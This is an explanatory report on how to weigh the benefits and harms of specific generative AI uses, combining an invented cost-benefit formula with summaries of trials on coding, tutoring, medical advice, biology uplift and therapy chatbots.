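All the numbers in this example are invented. The café owner would otherwise spend ten minutes with a dictionary. She can't read the other language, so she checks nothing, and after a mistake a waiter spends five minutes explaining what the dish really is. A hospital doctor is sending a patient home with written instructions about medicines and warning signs. Using a chatbot to translate them saves her 30 minutes over the usual method. She reads the patient's language fairly well, spends ten minutes checking, and catches four errors in five. Each error she misses counts as a loss of 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which covers a second trip to hospital and an allowance for the pain and danger.

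| | Menu | Discharge instructions | Discharge instructions, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right output (p) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gain when right (B) | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of catching an error (d) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of redoing the work (R) | – | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Checking cost (C) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Value per use (V)** | **+9.25** | **−1.9** | **+15.6** |

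For the discharge instructions at 95% accuracy, the three parts of the formula are a gain of 28.5 minutes, an average loss of 20.4 minutes from errors, and 10 minutes spent checking.

The chatbot is right equally often in the first two columns, but the verdicts are opposite, so a buyer learns very little from a seller's claim of 95% accuracy. Even "translating a menu" may be too broad a description of a use. The café owner's sum stays positive as long as an uncaught error wastes less than 190 minutes, and a misnamed soup won't waste that much. But if the menu also lists allergens, a missing "contains nuts" could kill someone. Dish names and allergen warnings therefore count as two uses, because separating them could change the verdict.

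The third column differs from the second only in the model's accuracy. The benefits outweigh the harms once *p* passes about 95.4%, so a hospital that rightly rejected the use in spring might have good reason to adopt it by autumn, with a more accurate model. Because a judgment about a use goes out of date as models change, whoever writes it should record the model and the date.

The total also hides who gets what. At 95% accuracy the doctor comes out 18.1 minutes ahead, after paying for the checking and the occasional rework. The patient comes out 20 minutes behind. Improving the model to 99% shrinks the patient's average loss to 4 minutes but doesn't remove it, because in this example the time saved all belongs to the doctor. (A patient who would otherwise have gone home with instructions in a language they can't read would gain a great deal.)

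This split gives the doctor a reason to stop checking. Checking is worthwhile overall when (1 − p) × d × (L − R) is greater than C. For the discharge instructions at 95% accuracy, ten minutes of the doctor's checking prevents an average loss to the patient of about 80 minutes. If she skips the check, her own gain rises from 18.1 minutes to 28.5, while the patient's average loss rises from 20 minutes to 100. A busy doctor may skip it even if she cares about the patient. For the menu, even a perfect check would save only about 15 seconds on average, so the café owner is right not to check.

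A more thorough check may be more worthwhile than a better model. Suppose a professional translator spends 20 minutes checking each document and catches 98% of errors. The value at 95% accuracy then rises from −1.9 to +6, and the patient's average loss falls from 20 minutes to 2.

The assessor subtracts a share of system-wide harm from each of these totals. If nobody can calculate that share, the assessor can still describe the harm in words beside the total. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to document any risk that they will not or cannot measure.

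A result as close to zero as −1.9 is also not very reliable. If an uncaught error were counted as 1,800 lost minutes instead of 2,000, the result would be just above zero, and nobody can estimate the harm of a medical error that precisely. At 99% accuracy the result is much more reliable, because it stays positive until an uncaught error counts as about 9,800 lost minutes. Reporting the break-even point with the result is more honest than reporting the result alone, and it gives people who disagree a specific number to debate.

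### Finding realistic numbers

The best way to estimate *p* is to have experts judge real outputs without knowing where they came from. A 2025 comparison, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, did this for four languages. Professional translators scored 148 sections per language from each source. The share of sections with errors that could affect a patient's care was:

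| Language | AI | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The description of this use has to include the language, because a single figure for "AI translation of discharge instructions" would have been useless. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a smaller pilot from 2026, also found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model produced acceptable Spanish. Reviewers flagged one case because of regional differences in vocabulary. Models have improved since the 2025 comparison, so its Somali figure probably overstates the danger today. A hospital would have to repeat the test to learn by how much.

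The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. The AI made a serious error in 7% of Spanish sections but in 23.5% of complete sets of instructions, since each set has several sections. The formula should use the second figure because the patient takes home the whole set.

The baseline has errors too, as the right-hand column of the table shows. In the invented example, suppose that one professional translation in a hundred contains an uncaught error that causes a loss of 2,000 minutes. The baseline then has an average loss of 20 minutes, the same as the patient's average loss from the chatbot at 95% accuracy. These losses cancel out, leaving only the doctor's gain, so the value of the use rises from −1.9 to +18.1. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers,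 as a real case of people overlooking the baseline.

Good evidence on how many errors people catch is harder to find. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that write up medical consultations from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a fall of nearly 90%, a little better than the four in five assumed for the doctor. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. According to the review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A doctor will probably see that "twice daily" has become "twice weekly", but she could easily miss that a sentence about fever has been left out.

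People who check AI output in a trial may also be more careful than people on a ward. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (2026), a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, points out that supervised drafting relies on experts finding every critical error. The study calls this doubtful, since reviewers tend to trust AI output too much (*automation bias*) and do worse under real work pressure. An assessor who takes *d* from a trial should repeat the calculation with a lower value. If the doctor catches only half the errors, the value of the discharge instructions at 95% accuracy falls from −1.9 to about −32.

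### Tasks that are hard to check

Some tasks have results that are easy to check reliably. A programmer can run a test on new code, and a pupil can put x = 2 back into the equation. Other tasks, such as writing a charity's five-year plan or planning a research project, have no agreed right answer. Kapoor and colleagues, who examine whether AI can automate AI research, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. They say most tests of whether AI can automate this research use verifiable tasks, on which AI has improved rapidly. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

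When a task is open-ended, the output is less likely to be good, checking it takes longer, and the checker catches fewer errors. It is also less clear what counts as an error. Two experienced directors may disagree about whether the charity's plan is sound, and its results won't be known for years. The formula then needs a range of values in place of each number. If the range for V runs from well below zero to well above it, the assessor can't tell whether the use would do more good than harm.

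The stakes of a task don't always rise with the difficulty of checking it, which depends partly on the user. A wrong dose in translated instructions is dangerous, but someone who reads both languages can find it quickly, while someone who doesn't can't find it at all. If the doctor in the example knew no Somali and had a patient who spoke only Somali, her *d* would be zero, and the value at 95% accuracy would be −71.5 even if she saved the ten minutes of checking.

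### Choosing a model

The formula has only two outcomes, right and wrong, but a chatbot can also reply "I don't know." That reply usually leaves the user no worse off than the baseline, apart from a wasted minute. A wrong answer in the same situation could do far more harm, so it matters how often a model guesses.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a model's guessing rate with questions of factual recall in areas such as law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A guessing rate of 50% means that when a model fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

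The leading models of autumn 2026 differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of guessing.

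Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which works out as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For three of the models, these figures are enough to calculate roughly how the responses divide:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

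Which of the three models is best depends on the use. Suppose that a right answer saves ten minutes, a partial or missing answer makes no difference, and nobody checks the answers. If a wrong answer loses five minutes, Opus 5.5 comes out narrowly ahead of Carbon, with Argon third. If a wrong answer loses 150 minutes, the order reverses, and Argon is the only one worth using. The model that gets the most answers right is therefore the better choice for settling a pub argument, but someone asking about drug interactions should prefer the one that is more likely to hold back an answer that would be wrong.

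These percentages make the models look far worse than they would be on ordinary requests, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. The test also measures recall, so a model that can look things up may do much better. The differences between models are more useful than the percentages themselves.

They also suggest that the next model may not fix a use that was judged harmful. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon guessed more than Argon. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was more likely than its predecessor to leave key facts out of its answers to questions about software. If the same happened with medical text, a hospital that upgraded would get more of the errors that doctors find hardest to see. Reviews should therefore take place after every change of model, including changes that the maker describes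 as improvements, as well as on scheduled dates.

### How the published guides compare

Several organisations have published guides for people who must judge a particular use of generative AI. The guides share much of their procedure and differ mainly in whose losses they include.

In business, the best-known version is a cost equation from Rama Ramakrishnan, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management. His article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Practical Guide to Gaining Value From LLMs*, tells managers to split a process into tasks, apply the equation to each one, and run a pilot where the task passes. Romero (2026), in *Generative AI Cost Equation*, writes the test out as an inequality:

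cost of using AI + cost of adapting it + cost of detecting and fixing errors < cost of the manual process

The advice to split a job into tasks is sound. MIT Sloan's *How to find the right business use cases for generative AI* gives the example of a university professor, whose job has 25 tasks in an official US database. A chatbot can help prepare assignments, but it can't do much to moderate a class discussion. The equation also includes the work of adapting the tool, which V leaves out. Suppose a hospital spends 100 hours setting up its translation tool. At 99% accuracy, the tool is still worthwhile for 1,000 documents, because setup adds only 6 minutes to each. It is no longer worthwhile for 100 documents, because setup adds an hour to each.

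But the equation counts only costs to the business. MIT Sloan mentions errors that human monitors miss, but as a risk to the firm's brand and reputation. A hospital that applied the equation to the invented discharge instructions would calculate a net gain of 18.1 minutes at 95% accuracy and go on to a pilot, unless it expected complaints or lawsuits to cost it more than that. It would count the patient's 20 minutes only if the patient complained.

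California's guide for its state agencies, *Evaluating use cases*, is much better on this point. It tells officials to consider groups that a tool may affect unexpectedly, and the severity, scale and duration of the effects. It also has them ask what problem they are solving, what the alternatives are, and who will monitor the tool, and it warns them about automation bias. But it gives no method for combining the answers, so two officials could give identical answers and still reach opposite decisions. The state has also promised guidelines on historically vulnerable communities but has not yet added them to the toolkit.

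DataKind, which helps charities use data, recommends a simpler method. A charity places each possible use on a chart of risk against impact and starts with one that is low in risk and high in impact. This is quick and doesn't require made-up estimates of time. DataKind's guide is unusual in listing upstream harms among the risks, including poor treatment of the workers who test the models. But a single position on a chart can't show that one group benefits and another bears the risk, so a charity would need to record that separately.

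The "Map" part of NIST's framework comes closest to the full procedure. It covers what an organisation should find out before it builds or adopts a system, including the purpose, users and setting, the expected benefits, the financial and other harms from errors, and the arrangements for human oversight. Organisations should estimate the likelihood and size of each good or bad effect from sources such as past uses and public incident reports. They should then make an initial "go/no-go decision" and revisit the exercise as the system and its setting change. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance for risk, so a hospital would have to decide for itself how many mistranslations are too many. NIST is now revising the framework.

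### What the sum cannot settle

If the hospital uses the better model to translate instructions for 1,000 patients, its doctors gain about 19,600 minutes on the invented figures. Two patients receive a serious error that nobody catches, and lose 2,000 minutes each. The total is strongly positive, but the two patients don't share in the gain, and nobody asked them whether saving the doctors' time justified the risk to their safety.

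Giving more weight to an uncaught error doesn't fully solve this problem, because enough saved minutes will still outweigh it. Many people believe that small gains to others can't make up for some losses. One way to respect that belief is to set a limit that holds however large the gain. The hospital could refuse any tool that leaves patients with more serious errors than its human translators do, no matter how much time it saves. The formula can then help to pick the best of the remaining tools. Someone who reasons from moral rules would set the limits first anyway.

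The formula also leaves out consent. A patient might or might not prefer an AI translation now to a human one tomorrow, but V is the same even if they are never offered the choice. Even if the webcam software for exams becomes more accurate, it will still film flatmates who never agreed to be filmed.

Dignity can count against a use even when the tool makes no mistakes. A hospital could have a chatbot write to families whose relatives have died. The letters might be accurate, kind and quick to produce, but some families would still feel wronged if they learned that no person had thought about what to write to them.

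At CASMI's workshop, the researcher Ryan Jenkins presented a "Human Impacts Scorecard", which uses a broad theory of human wellbeing to quantify a system's effects on people. Such a scorecard would stop an assessor from considering only time, but it would not determine how much of one person's wellbeing may be given up for another's.

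## Controlled experiments: how results vary with task, user and design

Randomised trials are the most direct way to measure what a tool does for people. Researchers have run them with programmers, students, members of the public with medical questions and beginners in a biology laboratory. Trials of AI used for the same purpose often disagree, because whether it helps depends not only on its purpose but also on how the tool is designed, who is using it and when the trial took place.

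### Making decisions and creating content

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations (SD) below whichever of the two was better alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. In a typical set of scores, about two thirds lie within one SD of the average.)

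When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination lost 0.27 SD, but it gained 0.19 SD when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since its confidence interval (−0.09 to +0.48) includes zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The result also depends on the baseline. The same combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 SD better than people working alone. That figure is the relevant one for a clinic where a doctor will always make the final decision. The loss of 0.23 SD matters only to an organisation that could give the whole task to either the person or the AI, whichever does it better.

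The relative skill of people and the AI had a larger effect than the type of task. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it.

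Most of these experiments predate the spread of chatbots, and only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks. Later trials of generative AI fit the division between deciding and creating only loosely. For example, programming is a creation task, but trials of AI in programming have produced opposite results.

### Programmers who became slower, then probably faster

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task in the summer of 2024. The engineers with three AI features finished in about 21% less time, though the margin of error was large.

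A year later, by contrast, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete their work when they were allowed to use AI. The researchers, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who maintain large open-source projects and had them list 246 tasks they already wanted to do. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

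The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If an employer had asked them whether the tool was worth buying, they would have said yes.

Both trials involved writing software, but the work was quite different. The Google engineers all did the same task, set by the researchers. METR's developers had worked on their own projects for five years on average, and those projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. A tool has less to offer someone who already knows the code well. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations of the slowdown, so no single cause accounts for the result.

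METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both margins include zero effect, so either result could be due to chance.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the keenest AI users. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explored how much the missing work could matter and, under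 assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

A use that slowed experts down in early 2025 was probably speeding them up a year later. A school or company that relied on the early 2025 trial today would be relying on results from tools its staff no longer use.

### One model, two tutors

The clearest case of one model having two different effects comes from a trial in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which nearly a thousand pupils took part in mathematics classes. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

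The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. In two, every pupil had a laptop with a chatbot. In the third, pupils had their notes and textbook. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked through practice problems and took an exam with all books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, so anyone who had understood the practice was well prepared.

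The two chatbots looked the same and differed only in their hidden instructions. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both sets of instructions for one problem, finding the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The plain chatbot, GPT Base, had instructions to help the pupil solve the problem and follow the pupil's requests carefully. GPT Tutor had instructions to ask what the pupil had tried, start with the smallest useful hint and never give the full solution. Its instructions also included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as thinking that the slope of the original line is 2 instead of 2/3.

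The average scores, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades, were:

| | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. But on the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had no chatbot. GPT Tutor's estimated effect on exam scores was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way.

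The evidence suggests that GPT Base harmed learning because pupils copied its answers, rather than because it taught them wrong methods. It was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. On problems where it tended to reason badly, pupils who used it lost marks in practice, but there was no sign that they did any worse on the matching exam problem. If they had learned its faulty methods, they should have done worse there too. Pupils also lost about as many practice marks from its arithmetic errors as from its faulty reasoning, although they could have caught many of the arithmetic errors by following the working. Their most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, which is also consistent with copying.

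The pupils had a reason to copy, because practice scores counted towards their final grades. Those with GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't.

GPT Tutor withheld answers but was also given the correct ones, so the trial can't show exactly how much each difference contributed. A 2026 model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, which would make its answers more tempting to copy, so the age of GPT-4 is not a good reason to dismiss the harm. A more serious limitation is that the exam came straight after the practice, and nobody knows whether the gap would have grown or closed by the end of the year.

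The two chatbots would have had identical use-case entries if the entries had included only the items suggested earlier. Yet whether the pupils lost anything depended on a few paragraphs of instructions.

Some of the same researchers then tested a different part of the design. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues studied 770 pupils from ten high schools in Taipei who spent five months in 2025 learning to program in Python. Every pupil had the same chatbot, which held back answers until the pupil had made a real effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem, based partly on their conversations with the chatbot.

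The second group did 0.15 SD better on a final exam taken without devices. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Everyone had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether pupils would have done better with a textbook.

### Why some learners gain and others lose

Claims about AI and learning are often poorly supported. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 224 papers that discuss harms of generative AI in university computing courses. Harm to students' knowledge and thinking was the best-supported category, but only 28% of the harms in it had supporting evidence.

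The existing trials of plain chatbots have had conflicting results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms were allowed to use AI and were given ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Their essays were no more alike than the other students' essays, unlike the AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

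Shen and Tamkin (2026) got the opposite result in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In a trial published by Anthropic, they asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Study* identifies the assistant as GPT-4o, so the model probably doesn't explain the difference. The engineers with AI were not significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards they averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score, though news reports called it "17% lower".

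In both trials, people who asked for explanations did better than people who had the AI do the work. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked conceptual questions scored at least 65% on the quiz, while those who delegated the coding scored below 40%. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them handed in better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI.

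However, the learners chose how to use the AI, so the keenest ones may have been those who asked for explanations, and they would have learned more anyway. The groups were also tiny. Only about seven of the undergraduates who used AI (9%) relied on it mainly to do the writing.

Other experiments show the same pattern and have mostly the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved performance while it was available but reduced it by 0.42 SD once it was removed. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help on request, then without it again. Their own effort made a difference to their progress, but how often they asked for help did not, after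 allowing for effort and starting ability. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided who could get answers on demand.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent trial and one of the most favourable. The researchers worked for Handshake AI and invited students through the company's platform. The trial took place in summer 2026 with 2,383 students. Some received an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, from an AI model or a human tutor, while the rest watched unrelated videos.

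The students with AI tutors improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those with no tutor, or up to two extra correct answers out of 27. Their gains were equivalent to those from human tutors on the whole test and its mathematical part, but the trial could not confirm equivalence on the verbal part. The AI tutors ran on short, simple instructions, so a simple design is not necessarily harmful when pupils have no homework to hand in.

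Converting the results to standard deviations allows a rough comparison:

| Trial | Learners and tool | Compared with | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Engineers, coding assistant | Coding by hand | −0.74 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Pupils, GPT Base | Notes and textbook | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Pupils, GPT Tutor | Notes and textbook | −0.01 SD |
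| Chung and colleagues | Pupils, chatbot with adaptive problems | Same chatbot, fixed order | +0.15 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, ChatGPT | Reading and web search | +0.28 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Students, AI tutors | Unrelated videos | about +0.38 SD |

The tests and baselines differ too much for the results to be ranked. The last figure is also scaled by the spread of students' gains instead of the spread of their scores. Still, all six rows fall under "learning with AI", and their effects range from a large loss to a useful gain.

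*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled many earlier studies, found no significant difference between academic disciplines, types of learning task or versions of ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that naming the task helps. It doesn't prove that there is no difference, and a category such as "knowledge acquisition" includes both students who want hints and students who want answers. But if most of the variation is within such categories, a teacher learns very little from knowing that a student uses AI for physics rather than history.

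### Medical advice for the public

A chatbot capable of giving the right answer can still fail to convey it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this on 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read about someone with symptoms at home and imagined being that person. The ten scenarios included a blood clot in the lungs, gallstones and a common cold. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

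When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. Most of that accuracy disappeared once a person was involved:

| Who gave the answer | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | Less than 34.5% |

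People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one, which implies that a little under half of them named one. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to people's decisions about what to do next. Most people in every group chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. A doctor would have asked for it, but the chatbots often replied without requesting it. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

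The rest of the loss came from how people used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The man with chest pain would also have to work out which suggestions were correct.

The models' exam results did not predict these failures. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% when the people using them scored below 20% on the scenarios. Simulations in which a second AI model played the patient did not predict the failures either. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to real participants' scores on the same scenarios. An assessor who estimated *p*, the chance of a right output, from the models' own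 performance would have put it at about 95%, nearly three times the rate users achieved.

Even people with medical training may diagnose less accurately with a language model than the model does alone. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The trial used invented cases, so the participants were not frightened or in pain, and its models are now two years old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in 2024. A chatbot that interviewed its users properly before answering might do much more good, but testing this would require a new trial with real people.

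### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments worry that AI could enable people without training to make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory similar to those involved in producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

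Novices working at a computer benefited much more from AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. AI failed to help on only one test, which required long written answers about viruses.

"Helping a novice with biology" is too broad a use to judge, because a chatbot can explain how to grow cells but can't do the physical lab work. A finding about how well it explains could be dangerously misleading about how much it helps in the lab, and vice versa. The laboratory result applies to models from mid-2025, and it might change with a later model that could watch a video of the bench and correct mistakes.

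### Therapy and companionship

Two trials from 2025 seem to contradict each other about whether talking to a chatbot is good for people. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested their therapy chatbot, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression had improved by more than 0.8 standard deviations compared with people on a waiting list. That is a large effect, but the waiting-list group got no treatment from the trial, so the result doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, which few providers of commercial chatbots do.

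OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the other trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly varied whether it replied in speech or text and what kinds of topics people discussed. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But people chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

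Both findings could be true of the same person, since a month of conversations might relieve someone's depression while making it easier to stay at home. Neither trial set out to test that, and a trial can only detect harms that its designers thought to measure.

### Effects that outlast or escape a trial

Nearly all of these trials ended within weeks, and several tested learning within minutes of practice. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and by then the gain on the test had fallen by nearly half. The best available evidence for longer periods comes from observational records, where nobody assigned people to a tool.

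*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern of practice associated with AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite international contests. The most talented programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, or those contests may filter out anyone who used AI in place of practice. Records alone can't fully separate these explanations, or rule out that people who were losing interest turned to AI.

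Trials also don't usually measure effects on people outside them. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that their cheapest effective AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. Families would benefit from the lower cost, but tutors could lose their income, which the trial did not measure. The GRE is also partly a competition for places, so graduate schools will not admit more students if every applicant scores two questions higher.

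Another growing limitation is who agrees to take part. METR's developers had begun to refuse work without AI less than a year after the first trial. As more people come to depend on these tools, researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group, and those who volunteer will be less typical.

### Whether the use case is the right unit

None of these trials gave people the same tool for several purposes and compared the results. The claim that benefits and harms vary with the use therefore depends on comparing separate trials, which also differ in their models, participants and tests. The evidence that design matters is stronger, because Bastani and colleagues changed the design and kept the purpose the same. The evidence about users falls between these two in strength, because researchers can compare beginners with more experienced pupils in trials such as Chung and colleagues',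 but can't assign pupils a level of experience.

A use case defined only by its purpose is therefore too broad to judge. "Mathematics practice for high-school pupils" was harmful with GPT Base and roughly neutral with GPT Tutor. The entry for a use needs to include the model, its date and a description of the deployment, especially how it responds when someone asks for the answer. It should also describe what users can already do, not just their role. For example, a member of the public and a nurse asking about chest pain would leave out different details.

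How people will use a tool is harder to include in a definition because nobody knows it in advance. A school can approve a chatbot for explanations and find that most pupils use it to copy answers. It therefore makes sense to run a short pilot, read some of the conversations and test the pupils without the tool.

The user's purpose still determines which result matters, even when the model, instructions and data are the same. For an adult who needs a set of equations solved for work and has no interest in learning algebra, the practice results from the Turkish experiment are the relevant ones, and GPT Base is a clear improvement on a textbook. For a pupil, the exam results matter more, and by that measure the same chatbot does harm.

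## Evidence from tools in service: usage records, workplace roll-outs and incident reports

In a trial, researchers decide what people use the tool for, but outside trials people decide for themselves and researchers have to rely on observation. AI companies' records show how common each use is. When an employer introduces a tool gradually, researchers can compare the staff who have it with those still waiting for it. Reports from journalists, courts and members of the public show how a use can go wrong, though people often mistake the number of reports for a measure of how dangerous the use is.

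### How companies sort conversations without reading them

In September 2025, OpenAI published a study, written with the Harvard economist David Deming, of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI now updates the figures regularly under the name Signals. No employee reads the messages. Software removes personal details, and a language model then gives each message one of 23 labels, such as "translation" or "computer programming", using the earlier messages as context. The model also labels each message as work or non-work. OpenAI's instructions to the model include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work.

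OpenAI groups the 23 labels into seven topics. It adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can trace them back to a single message. OpenAI (2026) says it publishes figures only for groups that are large enough.

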